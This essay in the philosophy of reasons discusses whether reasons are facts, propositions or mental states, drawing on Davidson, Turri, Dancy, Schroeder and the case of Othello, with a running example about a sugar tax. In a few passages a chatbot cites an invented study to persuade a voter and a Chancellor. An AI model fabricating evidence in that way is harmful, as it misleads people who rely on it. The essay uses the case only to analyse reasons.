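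Kieran Setiya and others defend another account, on which a reason is a premise of good reasoning. In Way's (2017) version, from *Reasons as Premises of Good Reasoning*, the fact that p is a reason for someone to respond in a certain way if there is a good pattern of reasoning from the belief that p to that response. The reasoning may also start from other correct attitudes the person has. For example, if someone rightly intends to catch a train and leaving now is the only way to catch it, good reasoning leads from that intention and a belief in that fact to an intention to leave now. McHugh and Way, in *What is Good Reasoning?*, add that good reasoning takes people from fitting attitudes, such as true beliefs, to further fitting attitudes, other things being equal.

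Outweighed reasons are a problem for this account. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch but could save a life by breaking the promise. The promise is still a reason to go to lunch, but it would be bad reasoning to think "I promised" and go. Way replies that a good pattern of reasoning can be defeasible, meaning that further information can make it bad to follow. Moving from "I promised" to keeping the promise is a good pattern, but not when combined with the belief that a life is at stake. This seems right, but we still need to know how much weight a defeated reason has.

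Mark Schroeder holds that a reason is a fact that helps explain why an action would promote something the person desires. If Ronnie wants to dance, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for him to go. This account is less plausible for beliefs. The fact that Bob's fingerprints are on the murder weapon is a reason to think he is the murderer, even for someone with no desire to know who did it. Kearns and Star observe that most philosophers who explain reasons for action in terms of desires would not explain reasons for belief that way.

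Another view, the value view, is that reasons are facts that explain why something would be good, whether or not anyone wants it. Way objects that it might be good for someone to be a little taller or to have turquoise hair, but there are no reasons to *be* taller, only reasons to do things that might make one taller. A defender of the view could restrict it to things that people can do or hold for reasons, but would then have to explain the restriction. The reasoning account explains it easily, because people can't become taller by reasoning.

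All these accounts can require reasons to be facts, but they don't all explain why. On Broome's account, reasons must be facts because only what is true can explain anything. Way's account appeals to good reasoning, which can start from a false belief, so it has to add the requirement that the premise be true. An account that uses probability to say what counts as evidence has to add a truth requirement too.

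### Bayes' rule and the sugar-tax study

For beliefs, we can be more precise about what counting in favour is. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. On the probabilistic reading, E counts for H when

$$P(H \mid E) > P(H)$$

A fact E counts in favor of believing a hypothesis H if H is more probable given E than it would otherwise be, and against believing H if H is less probable given E. How much E counts depends on what else the listener knows, so the same fact can be strong evidence for one listener and weak evidence for another.

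Bayes' rule tells us how much the probability should change. The most convenient version uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The left-hand side is the odds of H after learning E. It equals the original odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable E is if H is true than if H is false. E counts for H if the ratio is above 1, counts against H if it is below 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1.

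We can apply this to the voter, who began with 0.40 confidence that the tax would work. The odds were therefore 0.40 to 0.60, or 2 to 3. The voter's other numbers imply that a study would find a fall in obesity with probability 0.40 if the tax works and about 0.067 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 6. If the voter became certain of the finding, the odds would be

$$\frac{2}{3} \times 6 = 4$$

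or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.80. (In the original story the voter reached only 0.75, because they were not completely certain that the study had found this.)

Odds also help explain why reasons don't simply add up. Suppose a second study has the same likelihood ratio and is independent of the first, in the sense that once we know whether the tax works, learning one study's result doesn't change the probability of the other's. The odds then rise to 24 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. But if the voter reads about the first study again in another newspaper, the odds barely change. If obesity was falling just as fast before the tax, that fact undercuts the study, because the finding is then about equally probable whether or not the tax works. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the study no longer supports the tax.

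This reading covers only evidence, so it leaves out incentives such as the £10,000 for believing in the tax. Way's *Two Arguments for Evidentialism* describes evidentialism as the view that all reasons to believe something are evidence for it, while pragmatists hold that incentives can be reasons too. This reading can therefore be a complete account of reasons for belief only if evidentialists are right. It also doesn't tell us what counts in favour of an intention or a fear, which depend on more than how probable something is.

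The inequality, like the voter's original calculation, doesn't require E to be true. So on the fact view, a reason for belief must both raise the probability of what is believed and be a fact. The invented study meets only the first requirement. But a chatbot the voter had found reliable did report the study, and that fact may also raise the probability that the tax works. The voter may therefore have had *some* reason to change their mind, even on the fact view, though not the one the chatbot cited.

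The effect of mentioning a fact can also differ from the support the fact provides. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues studied how people react to speakers who give reasons for their own actions. On a simple Bayesian model, hearing more good reasons should never make a listener less convinced. But in their experiment, people took seemingly unnecessary reasons as a sign that the speaker expected them to disagree. This also seemed to make the reasons less effective, although the evidence for that was less conclusive. The listeners' reaction may be rational, because when a speaker argues at length for something that seemed obvious, this is some evidence that there is more to be said against it.

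### Facts that nobody knows

On the fact view, something can be a reason even if nobody is aware of it. This is often plausible. A detective looking for evidence, for example, assumes there may be some that nobody has found. But the view has surprising consequences for action. In an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson, you come home and are about to turn on the light. Through a coincidence nobody could have foreseen, flipping the switch will cause a small lightning flash in your neighbour's home and burn them badly. This seems to count strongly against flipping the switch, so if every fact matters, you ought not to flip it. Thomson accepts this conclusion, but many people find it hard to accept.

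Kearns and Star discuss a similar case, in which John is in a building with a well-hidden time bomb. They distinguish between there being a reason and someone having it. There is a reason for John to leave, but he doesn't have it, because he doesn't know about the bomb. Similarly, we can say that there is a reason not to flip the switch, even though you don't have it and wouldn't be to blame for flipping the switch. This distinction also fits what Enoch calls purely epistemic reason-giving. When a friend tells John about the bomb, John comes to have the reason to leave.

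Schroeder's example of Nate is more difficult. Nate loves successful surprise parties and hates unsuccessful ones. Unknown to him, his friends are waiting in the living room to surprise him. This seems to be a reason for him to go into the living room, but if anyone tells him about it, the party is no longer a surprise and the reason disappears. A friend might get him to go in by asking for help with the television, but she can't do it by giving him this reason. If the party is a reason, some reasons can't be used for rational persuasion.

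Nate's case is also a problem for the view that reasons are premises of good reasoning, since he can't reason from the fact that a surprise party is waiting for him. Logins gives a similar example of a person who doesn't know that the building they are in is on fire. The fact that there is a fire they don't know about seems to count in favour of checking the building, but they can't use this fact in their reasoning. Broome's account avoids this problem, because a fact can help explain what someone ought to do even if that person can't think about it.

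Supporters of the reasoning view could deny that the party is a reason. Paakkunainen (2017), in *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?*, defends a version on which reasons are considerations that good, well-informed deliberation takes into account. If Nate were well informed, there would be no surprise for him to take into account. Perhaps his reason is that there is something he would enjoy in the living room, which he could learn without spoiling the surprise. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fully remove the impression that the party itself favours going in, because the party is why he would enjoy something there.

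Perspectivists think these cases show that the fact view includes too much. They hold that a fact bears on what someone ought to do only if it is within that person's reach. Some versions require the person to know the fact, while others require only that the person be in a position to know it or to believe it reasonably. Perspectivists also disagree about facts outside the person's reach. Some say these are not reasons at all, while others say they are reasons but don't affect what the person ought to do. Either way, it is not true that you ought to leave the light off.

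Perspectivism fits our judgements about blame but fits advice less well. If you ask someone who knows about the lightning whether you ought to flip the switch, you want an answer based on what will happen, not on what you knew when you asked. A common compromise is that "ought" has more than one sense. When we deliberate or ask for advice, we try to find out what we ought to do given all the facts. What someone ought to do given what they know is more relevant to whether they are rational or deserve blame.

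Perspectivism also causes a problem for the rule that rational persuaders must not create practical reasons. Suppose the Chancellor could not have found out for herself that the tax would reduce child obesity. If facts beyond her reach are not reasons for her, this fact becomes a reason for her only when the adviser tells her about it. The adviser then seems to create the reason, so the rule would exclude one of the clearest cases of rational persuasion. Perspectivists could solve this by applying the rule only to people who change the facts, such as the developer with the bribe. The adviser could then give the Chancellor a reason by telling her something true. The chatbot still could not give her one by citing an invented study, because perspectivism requires a reason to be a fact as well as within reach.

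## Are the reasons people act on mental states?

Even if every reason that favours an action is a fact, the reasons people act on might be something else. The misinformed Chancellor had some reason for introducing her tax, but there was no fact about its effect on child obesity for her to act on. She wished to reduce child obesity and believed that the tax would do it. On the mental-state view, which philosophers also call psychologism, this wish and belief were her reason. This view dominated the philosophy of action for much of the late twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes it as a minority view, but it still has able defenders.

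### Davidson's primary reason

The standard version comes from a 1963 paper that opens Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argues that whenever someone acts for a reason, they have a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believe that their action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral views, aesthetic principles and passing urges. Someone can have a pro attitude towards an action without thinking it worthwhile, as a man might with a lifelong desire to drink a can of paint.

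Davidson calls this pair of states the primary reason for the action. The honest Chancellor's primary reason is that she wants to reduce child obesity and believes the tax will reduce it. In conversation we usually mention only one of the two, because the other is obvious.

A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. Wanting to turn on the light was the person's reason for flipping the switch, but not for alerting the prowler. The belief that forms part of a primary reason must therefore be about the action under a particular description.

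Davidson also claims that the primary reason causes the action. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers of the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes. Some thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern, as when we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal a turn. Davidson replies that the driver may have had this reason to raise his arm but raised it for another, such as to wave to a friend. To explain the action, we need to say that he raised his arm *because* he had the reason, and Davidson argues that his opponents have not explained this "because". The account of rational persuasion has a similar requirement, since someone may grasp a speaker's reasons and still change their mind for different ones.

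Davidson's example of stepping on toes shows why the mental-state view is attractive. The fact that you stepped on my toes can't explain why I stepped on yours unless I believe you did. But if I believe it, the belief explains my action whether or not it is true.

### Turri's deceived twin

In *The Ontology of Epistemic Reasons*, Turri defends the same kind of view about belief, known as statism, on which reasons are the believer's own mental states or events, such as beliefs and experiences. The paper is explicitly about the reasons on which people base their beliefs, not the reasons there are to believe something. Turri says the latter are always good, whereas people can base a belief on a bad reason.

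Turri sets four constraints on a theory of these reasons. A person's reason has to explain their belief. The theory should cover disbelief and withholding judgement as well as belief. It should not be too hard, under the theory, to explain why ordinary beliefs, such as those from perception, are reasonable. Ideally, the theory should also fit an intuition about a deceived twin.

Suppose your twin, Vic, has recently fallen into the power of an evil genius, who gives Vic experiences indistinguishable from yours. You and Vic each believe you are reading a philosophy paper, but only your belief is true. Turri finds it intuitive that you and Vic believe this for the same reasons. The genius's deception helps explain Vic's belief, but it is not Vic's reason for believing. The voter with the real study and the voter with the invented one differ in a similar but less extreme way.

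The mental-state view fits this intuition well. You and Vic have separate experiences of the same type, just as two people with the same model of car have "the same car". The fact view has trouble explaining the intuition, because it is a fact that you are reading a paper but not a fact that Vic is. However, the twin example doesn't favour mental states over propositions. You and Vic believe the same thing, so you can also share reasons if reasons are the things people believe.

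The mental-state view also gives this result only if the twins' mental states are alike. Some philosophers think that seeing a page is a different state from merely seeming to see one. Turri accepts that one could combine this idea with the mental-state view, but the combined view implies that you and Vic have different reasons.

Turri also relies heavily on the existence of bad reasons. People sometimes call a bad reason "no reason at all", but Turri compares this to saying that a defective knife is "not a knife". This seems right about many bad reasons, but the fact view can accept many of these too. If someone distrusts a colleague because he is left-handed, the reason is a terrible one, but it is still a fact. The difficult cases for the fact view are those in which the supposed reason is false, and it takes a further argument to show that people in these cases have a reason at all.

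### Turri against propositions

On the proposition view, a person's reason is what they believe or perceive to be so. Turri first objects that this view makes it circular to believe what you see. Suppose you see a rectangular surface in front of you and come to believe that it is there. Your reason would be the content of your experience, that there is a rectangular surface in front of you. But that is also what you come to believe, so you would believe it on the basis of itself. This seems circular, which is a problem for the view because there is nothing circular about trusting your eyes.

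One reply is that perceptual experiences don't have propositions as their contents. Turri answers that intuitions clearly do, and that the same problem arises when someone believes what seems intuitively true. Another reply draws on the philosopher Roy Sorensen's argument that not every argument that repeats its premise as its conclusion is circular. In one of Turri's examples, inspired by Sorensen, the premise and the conclusion are both "Some arguments contain their conclusion as a premise." Sorensen thinks that arguments like this rationally persuade people, and that no circular argument can do so. Turri denies the second claim, because a circular argument might rationally persuade us if the circle is well hidden and experts assure us that the argument is fine.

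A better answer, from Sylvan's *Epistemic Reasons I*, is that circularity requires inference. If I believe that I am in pain, it is natural to say that the fact that I am in pain justifies my belief. I respond directly to the pain, rather than inferring that I am in pain from the premise that I am in pain. If we can respond just as directly to what we see, believing it isn't circular either.

Turri's other objection is about withholding judgement. Nevil thinks that God exists only if there is no unnecessary suffering. He withholds judgement about whether there is any, so he also withholds judgement about whether God exists. According to Turri, the mental-state view correctly identifies Nevil's reasons as his belief about God and suffering and his withholding of judgement about suffering. The proposition view replaces these states with their contents, so it seems to imply that his reasons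 are that God exists only if there is no unnecessary suffering, and that there is unnecessary suffering. Anyone with those reasons should conclude that God does not exist, so the proposition view makes Nevil look unreasonable for withholding judgement.

Turri then supposes that a blow to the head happens to make Nevil believe that there is unnecessary suffering, and Nevil now concludes that there is no God. The proposition view seems to imply that he concludes this for exactly the same reasons that previously led him to withhold judgement, which is very hard to accept.

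Sylvan rejects the objection's assumption that the content of every attitude involved in someone's thinking must be one of their reasons. To believe something is partly to treat it as available as a premise, while to withhold judgement on it is to treat it as unavailable. Before the blow, Nevil's reason was that there wasn't enough evidence about suffering to settle the matter. Turri might reply that Nevil could lack the concept of evidence, just as he could lack the concept of withholding judgement. But Nevil only needs a thought like "It's hard to tell", not a technical concept, and it would be odd to withhold judgement rationally without such a thought.

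### Turri against facts

Turri's second objection to the fact view, after the deceived twin, concerns a man called Dick, who thinks Iraq is a threat to the United States. Asked why, Dick cites the fact that intelligence reports say Iraq has nuclear weapons. But he has misread the reports, which say it does not. The fact he cites does not exist, yet Turri thinks Dick obviously has a reason for his belief.

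Defenders of the fact view could say that Dick's reason is what the reports really said, but this would make him look irrational rather than mistaken. Some say instead that his reason is a fact "as he understands things". Turri thinks this sounds like a roundabout way of accepting the mental-state view, because Dick's understanding is then what prompts his belief. Turri prefers to say that Dick's reason is his experience of seeming to read that Iraq has the weapons.

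Arthur Collins argues in the opposite direction, that explanations in terms of mental states are about the world. Suppose you think the ferry is the only way across a river because the bridge is closed. If you say instead "because I believe the bridge is closed", Collins thinks you are still making a claim about the bridge, only more cautiously. Turri replies with the example of Randy, who calmly explains that he is leaving the country because he is enraged at his father. The explanation is true only if Randy is enraged, but he expresses no rage in giving it. Similarly, you could cite your belief about the bridge without expressing it.

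This comparison is not very convincing. Randy can report his rage with detachment, but it is hard to report your own belief without committing yourself to its truth. "I believe that the bridge is closed, but it isn't" sounds absurd. Still, Collins's point applies only to the first person. When someone else explains why you took the ferry, they can mention your belief about the bridge without making any claim about the bridge.

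### Turri's positive argument

Turri's main argument starts from what we need to know to understand someone's reasons. For Jeb to believe that he will win an election because he is ahead in the polls, he must be aware that he is ahead. So the relevant mental states are necessary, and Turri argues that they are also sufficient. Suppose Barry has a visual experience of a bear in his yard, and his habit of trusting his eyes leads him to believe that there is a bear outside. We can understand Barry's reason without knowing whether there was a bear. Turri concludes that the best explanation is that a person's reasons are their mental states, since adding anything else would be superfluous.

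The argument is strong against the view that we always act on facts, but weaker against the proposition view. A helpful description of Barry's experience has to include what it was an experience *of*, and therefore what he took to be true. Someone who thinks his reason was what he took to be true can agree that this description is enough.

One could also say that mental states only enable a reason to explain a belief. When the golfer Tiger Woods sinks a putt, his skill explains why the ball goes in, and gravity is a background condition. Perhaps Jeb's awareness of the polls is a background condition too. Turri responds with a test based on ordinary conversation. If a fire destroyed Belle's belongings, it would normally be odd to ask next why there was oxygen in her apartment. But if someone believes that Woods will sink a putt because he excels at putting, it is natural to ask why they believe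 that he excels at it. Turri infers that beliefs are not just background conditions.

The question "Why do you believe that he excels at putting?" can also be natural because the person asking usually wants to hear about the golfer's record, which supports the claim that he excels. They are looking for more reasons, and the question would be natural even if all the reasons were facts about golf. Because we already expect oxygen to be present, we don't usually ask about it. The test therefore doesn't show whether the belief is the reason or a condition for having it.

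Davidson's claim about causes can be used to argue for the mental-state view, since a belief can cause something and a proposition, being abstract, presumably can't. In a later paper, *Reasons, Answers and Goals*, Turri still favours the mental-state view but now thinks that defenders of the proposition view can effectively resist this argument. Turri compares having a reason to having the answer to a quiz question. If I win a prize because I have the answer, my having it causes me to win, but the answer itself, that Topeka is the capital of Kansas, doesn't cause anything. In the same way, *having* a reason could cause a belief although the reason doesn't. Defenders of the fact view could also reply that facts can be causes, which Sylvan notes is a view some philosophers hold.

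### Dancy's normative constraint

The best-known objection to the mental-state view comes from Jonathan Dancy. He argues that a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that could be among the reasons in favour of the action, since otherwise nobody could act for a good reason. He calls this the normative constraint. With its assumptions stated, the argument is roughly this:

1. People can act for good reasons.
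2. When someone acts for a good reason, the reason that motivates them is the very reason that favours the action.
3. The reasons that favour actions are facts.
4. A mental state is not a fact.
5. So when someone acts for a good reason, the reason that motivates them is not a mental state.

In the case of the well-informed Chancellor, the fact that the tax will reduce child obesity counts in its favour. If her motivating reason is a mental state, then that fact never moves her. Dancy finds this paradoxical, and it does sound strange. In Parfit's natural phrasing of the second premise, a normative reason becomes our motivating reason when we act for it.

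Turri replies that a mental state can be a good reason. Suppose that a state is a good reason for a belief if it reliably indicates that the belief is true. My experience of a rectangular surface reliably indicates that there is one in front of me, so it is a good reason to believe this. Much of what makes it reliable lies outside my mind, including the lighting and the laws of nature, but these things don't have to be part of my reason to make it a good one. On this account, the Chancellor's belief could be a good reason for the tax because it came from a reliable forecast.

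This reply is consistent, but Turri means a reason of good quality by "good reason", while Dancy means one of the considerations in favour. Turri has therefore shown that the mental-state view allows good reasoning, and in effect rejects the third premise, at least for the reasons on which we base beliefs. But Turri sets aside the reasons there are to believe things. If those are facts, we still need to know how someone can base a belief on one of them. A well-informed Chancellor wants to act on what will happen to children, and it is not very satisfying to tell her that she acted on a reliable state of mind instead.

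In *No reason for identity*, Mantel (2014) rejects the second premise, arguing that when someone acts for a normative reason, their motivating reason may represent that reason without being identical to it. The Chancellor's belief represents the fact that the tax will reduce obesity, and perhaps this is enough for the Chancellor to act for that fact. Similarly, a sailor can steer by a lighthouse even though the visual experience that guides her is not identical to the lighthouse.

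According to Mantel, philosophers normally use "motivating reason" for something other than a normative reason that motivates someone, such as whatever explains the action. Insisting that such a normative reason is also a motivating reason would therefore win only "a verbal victory". Mantel also thinks it plausible that people act for a normative reason only if their belief about it is true because of their competence. This would exclude a Chancellor who merely guessed correctly that the tax would work.

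The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a dilemma for the reply that matching content is enough. The reply might mean that the contents of beliefs motivate us, but contents are not mental states, so this abandons the mental-state view. Or it might mean that a mental state with the right content can itself be a good reason, but then it is unclear how the reply answers Dancy. A third reading seems possible, on which the mental state is not the good reason, but acting from it is how one acts *for* the good reason. This reading answers Dancy's argument by denying the second premise. Its drawback is that the reason people act on and the reason in favour always differ, even when all goes well.

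Another response is that motivating reasons are facts about the mind. If Jo runs because she is late, her reason might be the fact that she *believes* she is late. A fact is at least the right sort of thing to favour an action. But being late is normally what favours running, not believing that one is late, so this version satisfies Dancy's constraint only in a technical sense.

### What people think about when they decide

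The argument that Maria Alvarez considers the most telling against the mental-state view also applies to the fallback position that reasons are facts about the mind. When people decide what to do, they mostly think about the world and not about themselves. The Chancellor thinks about sugar, children and shopping bills, and she mentions the same things if someone asks for her reasons. If she listed her own beliefs instead, she would be changing the subject.

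People do sometimes act on facts about their own minds. Suppose a man believes that the light bulbs in his house are spying on him. If he unscrews them, his reason is that they are spying on him, or so he thinks. But if he notices that he has this belief and goes to see a psychiatrist, his reason is that he believes light bulbs are spying on him. That is an excellent reason to go, because the belief is so unlikely to be true. The example shows how unusual it is to act on the fact that one believes something. If the Chancellor's reason were a fact of this kind, she would be treating her belief about the tax the way the man treats his belief about the bulbs when he goes to the psychiatrist.

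Turri discusses a similar objection, using the example of the philosopher G. E. Moore, who tried to prove that external objects exist by holding up his hands and saying "Here is one hand, and here is another." The objection is that Moore was thinking about his hands, not his beliefs. Turri replies that Moore was still expressing two beliefs, which were part of his perspective, and so he was expressing his reasons. He also says that we share reasons by expressing our states of mind, much as people share memories of growing up in Detroit.

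Moore expressed beliefs, but it doesn't follow that he offered those beliefs as reasons. Every sincere assertion expresses a belief, even one that nobody offers as a reason for anything. So the reply makes the mental-state view compatible with how people deliberate, but doesn't support it.

A defender could say instead that people don't need to attend to their reasons at all. Whether this works depends on what we mean by a motivating reason. Mantel distinguishes two notions. In the deliberative sense, a motivating reason is a consideration that moves the person, and in the explanatory sense, it is something that explains the action. The argument from deliberation is very strong if we mean the deliberative notion. It is much weaker against Davidson, who was mainly asking what explains an action, because we can often explain what people do by citing states they weren't thinking about.

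Sylvan takes a related argument about evidence from Timothy Williamson. We use evidence to rule out hypotheses and update probabilities, so it must be something that can be inconsistent with a hypothesis. What the voter believes about the study can be inconsistent with the claim that the tax does nothing, but it is harder to see how the state of believing it could be. Someone who holds the mental-state view could reply that the voter should update on the *fact* that they have the belief, but that is different evidence from the study's finding. A voter can have the belief when no such study exists, so the fact that they have it may support the tax much less than the finding would.

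### Are even normative reasons facts?

Dancy's third premise, that the reasons in favour of actions are facts, is widely but not universally accepted. Mitova (2016), in *Clearing space for extreme psychologism about reasons*, argues that we should take seriously the view that all reasons, normative as well as motivating, are psychological states. Mitova agrees with defenders of the fact view that both kinds of reason must be the same sort of thing, but thinks that treating motivating reasons as facts commits us to an unattractive view of what exists. Dancy argues from the premise that facts favour actions to the conclusion that we act on facts. One could instead start from the premise that we act on psychological states and conclude that these states also favour actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists John Gibbons both as a defender of the mental-state view and among those who dissent from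 the consensus that normative reasons are facts.

This position avoids Dancy's problem completely, but it makes unknown reasons hard to explain. John has no mental state about the bomb hidden in the building he is in, so it is hard to say which mental state could be his reason to leave. If he has no reason until a friend warns him, her warning seems to create one, which was also a problem for perspectivism.

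Howard (2021), in *Primary Reasons as Normative Reasons*, proposes a view closer to the fact view. Howard starts from Davidson's pair of a belief and a desire, but takes the reason to be their *contents*, a fact paired with a goal. For example, a thirsty person's reason to drink water is the fact that water will quench their thirst, together with the goal of quenching it. Howard does not think that normative reasons are mental states, because people can have a moral reason to do something without the relevant beliefs or desires.

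The argument for including goals is that one fact can provide different reasons. Two people go to a baseball game because the Chicago Cubs are playing, one to see them win and the other to see them lose. They don't seem to go for the same reason. Similarly, an altruist and an egoist may both rescue a child because the child is drowning, the altruist to preserve life and the egoist to win praise. In *The Goals of Moral Worth*, Howard uses the same idea to defend the view that an act has moral worth when sufficient moral reasons motivate it. Knowing which fact motivated an act isn't enough to determine whether sufficient moral reasons did, since the same fact can motivate the same act in more than one way.

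Howard's most ambitious example has two drowning children, only one of whom you can save. One child's rich parents will reward the rescuer. Morally, you may save either. But suppose the fact that the rich child is drowning is both a moral reason and a self-interested reason to save that child. Howard argues that if we count this fact when weighing the moral reasons, the reward will wrongly strengthen the moral case for saving the rich child. If we leave it out, it will seem that we must save the other one. If we instead pair the fact with two different goals, we get two reasons and can count just the moral one.

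Cunningham, in *Factivism Defended*, replies that reasons are usually clusters of facts. The self-interested reason to save the rich child includes the fact that the parents are rich, and the moral reason does not. Even if a single fact were both a moral and a self-interested reason, it could have a different weight as each, just as one object can exert different kinds of force. This seems enough to answer the example of the drowning children. Cunningham says the baseball fans act on the same considerations but treat them differently, for instance as reasons to celebrate different results.

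Cunningham also raises a dilemma for Howard. The goal of making needy people worse off doesn't count in favour of anything, so only permissible goals can be part of genuine reasons. If a goal is permissible because there are good enough reasons to adopt it, those reasons also contain goals that must be permissible, and so on without end. Otherwise, Howard has to explain in non-normative terms what makes a goal permissible, which is a demanding task for an account of what reasons are made of.

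But Howard also argues, in *Ambidextrous Reasons (or Why Reasons First's Reasons Aren't Facts)*, that some facts provide both the right and the wrong kind of reason for the same attitude. If so, we can't identify each reason with a fact and still completely separate the two kinds. He suggests that facts constitute reasons without being identical to them, perhaps as clay constitutes a statue. This would make Dancy's third premise false as stated, but it would hardly help the mental-state view, because reasons made out of facts about obesity are still not states of the Chancellor's mind.

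The more serious threats to Dancy's argument are Mantel's denial that acting for a good reason requires the motivating reason to be identical to the good reason, and Mitova's suggestion that states of mind could be what favours actions. Even if both fail, the argument directly covers only people who act for good reasons, so it doesn't show what moved the misinformed Chancellor. To extend it to her, Dancy needs the premise that motivating reasons are the same sort of thing whether or not the person has the facts right. Philosophers dispute this too. Mantel notes that Jennifer Hornsby rejects a single account of how reasons explain actions, which allows the explanation to take one form when people know the relevant facts and another when they are mistaken.

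## Acting on something false

Othello kills Desdemona because he believes Iago's lie that she was unfaithful. Infidelity would not justify murder, but we can still ask what Othello's reason was. On the mental-state view, it was his believing that Desdemona was unfaithful. On the proposition view, it was the false proposition he believed, that she was unfaithful. Alvarez, who defends the fact view, answers that Othello had no reason, only an apparent one, meaning something he treated as a reason but that wasn't one.

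Cases like this can seem to favour the mental-state view. Littlejohn sets out the argument in *Reasons and Theoretical Rationality*. To apply it to Othello, we can imagine a second man whose mind is exactly like his but whose wife really was unfaithful.

1. Each man kills his wife partly because it seems to him that she was unfaithful.
2. Othello's reason can't be that his wife was unfaithful, because she wasn't, so it must be a state of his mind.
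3. Both men act for the same reason.
4. So the other man's reason must also be a state of his mind.

Littlejohn points out that the argument rests on three disputed assumptions. Defenders of the proposition view deny that a person's reason has to be true. Disjunctivists, who give separate accounts of people who know the facts and people who are mistaken, deny that the two men must share a reason. Alvarez denies that Othello acted for a reason at all. So the argument doesn't establish the mental-state view by itself, and we have to decide which answer fits the case best.

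### Othello's despair and what explains the killing

Othello despairs when he learns that Desdemona was faithful. Alvarez thinks this would be puzzling if his reason for killing her had been the fact that he believed she was unfaithful, since it is still true at the end of the play that he believed it. He discovers that she was not unfaithful, so her supposed infidelity must be what he took to demand her death.

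This is a good objection to the version of the mental-state view on which reasons are facts about the mind. It is weaker against the version on which Othello's reason is the belief itself, because a belief can be mistaken. Turri could say that Othello despairs because he learns that his reason was bad, but this explains the despair only by appealing to what the belief was about. On the other two answers, Othello discovers either that his reason was false or that he had no reason. Both explain his despair more directly, and neither explains it better than the other.

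The mental-state view does better when we ask why Othello killed Desdemona. His belief that she was unfaithful can explain the killing, but her infidelity can't, because it never happened. Alvarez replies that what explains an action need not be what motivated it, a distinction that also applies to the misinformed Chancellor.

Defenders of the proposition view can say the same, though some have tried to keep the explanation closer to what the person had in mind. Dancy once held that a falsehood can explain an action, which most philosophers find unacceptable. He now explains the killing by saying that Othello did it for the reason that Desdemona was unfaithful, and he denies that this implies she was. Alvarez thinks this still sounds paradoxical.

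In *Having False Reasons*, Comesaña and McGrath compare false reasons to false explanations in science. If two scientists offer rival explanations of the same thing, we call both of them explanations, even though at most one can be true. So we use the word "explanation" for falsehoods, but a scientist whose explanation is false has not told us why the thing happened. We want to know why Othello really killed Desdemona, so it seems better to say that his belief explains the killing.

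### Unger's observation

The main linguistic evidence against the proposition view comes from the philosopher Peter Unger, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Unger thinks it is inconsistent to say that someone's reason was that a store was going to close, but that the store wasn't going to close. "Othello's reason was that Desdemona was unfaithful, but she wasn't" sounds wrong in the same way, whereas "Othello believed that Desdemona was unfaithful, but she wasn't" sounds fine. The simplest explanation is that a person's reason has to be true.

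Comesaña and McGrath give another explanation, using the example of Sally, who turned down a job because she wrongly believed she had another offer. They agree that it is usually misleading to say that her reason was that she had another offer. But it seems fine to say this when everyone in the conversation knows that there was no other offer and somebody has just pointed out that Sally was told there was. It also seems fine to tell someone who doesn't know the story that Sally's reason was that she had another offer, and then add that her source was lying. If the first statement entailed that she had another offer, the addition should sound contradictory, like saying that Sally went to Arizona *again* but had never been there before.

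On their account, the statement about Sally's reason entails only that she *believed* she had an offer. People are usually right about such things, so listeners assume she had one. Adding "but she didn't" sounds odd because it doesn't explain her mistake, whereas mentioning the lying source does.

This is plausible, but a defender of the fact view can reply that we also say "He gave her a diamond, but it turned out to be glass", although the glass was never a diamond. When we tell a story, we often describe things as they seemed at the time and correct the description afterwards. Perhaps we do this when we talk about Sally's reason. So the way people talk gives some support to the fact view but does not settle the matter.

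### Objective and subjective reasons

Many philosophers think that dealing with mistakes requires two notions of a reason. Schroeder (2007), in *Having reasons*, argues for this with a case from Bernard Williams. Bernie asks for a gin and tonic at a party and believes that his glass contains one, but it is full of petrol. The fact that it is petrol is an excellent reason not to drink it. But since Bernie thinks he has the drink he asked for, it would be strange if he didn't even take a sip. And if he does take one, we wouldn't say that he did it for no reason.

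Schroeder concludes that Bernie *has* a reason to take a sip, although there is no reason *for* him to take one. He compares Bernie with Freddie, who likes dancing and knows that there will be dancing at a party. Freddie's reason to go is what he believes about the party, so Bernie's reason should be what he believes about the glass, that it contains gin and tonic. It can't be the fact that he believes this, because a well-informed friend listing the pros and cons of taking a sip would not put the belief among the pros, and Bernie himself wouldn't want to drink petrol just because he believed it was gin.

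It sounds contradictory to say that Bernie has a reason when there isn't one, and it would be if having a reason were like having an opera ticket, which must exist for you to have it. Schroeder thinks it is more like having a golf partner. Someone is your golf partner simply because of how they are related to you, and they needn't have been a golf partner already. Similarly, Schroeder thinks we call two different relations being a reason. Objective reasons are normative reasons as the fact view describes them, while subjective reasons depend on what the person believes. On Schroeder's preferred account, roughly, something you believe is a subjective reason if its truth would make it an objective reason. Parfit draws a similar distinction.

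On this account, Othello may not even have had a subjective reason to kill Desdemona, because her infidelity, if real, would not have favoured killing her. At most he had a subjective reason to do something else, such as leave her. So what motivates someone may not be a reason in either sense.

The distinction also lets Schroeder answer a short argument for the fact view. If Bernie has a reason to take a sip, it seems to be a reason for him to take one. Then there is a reason for him to take a sip, and that reason must be a fact. Schroeder rejects the first step, since having a reason and there being a reason are different relations. Comesaña and McGrath accept that step but think that "there is a reason" has two meanings. It can mean that some consideration, true or false, supports taking a sip, or that a supporting consideration is true. Only the first follows from Bernie's having a reason.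 Alvarez finds this puzzling, because saying that there is a reason means saying that the consideration *is* a reason, not merely that there is such a consideration. Schroeder's answer avoids this objection, but it requires two senses of "reason".

We use objective reasons to judge what someone ought to do, and subjective reasons to judge whether they are rational. Bernie ought not to drink from the glass, but he isn't irrational if he does.

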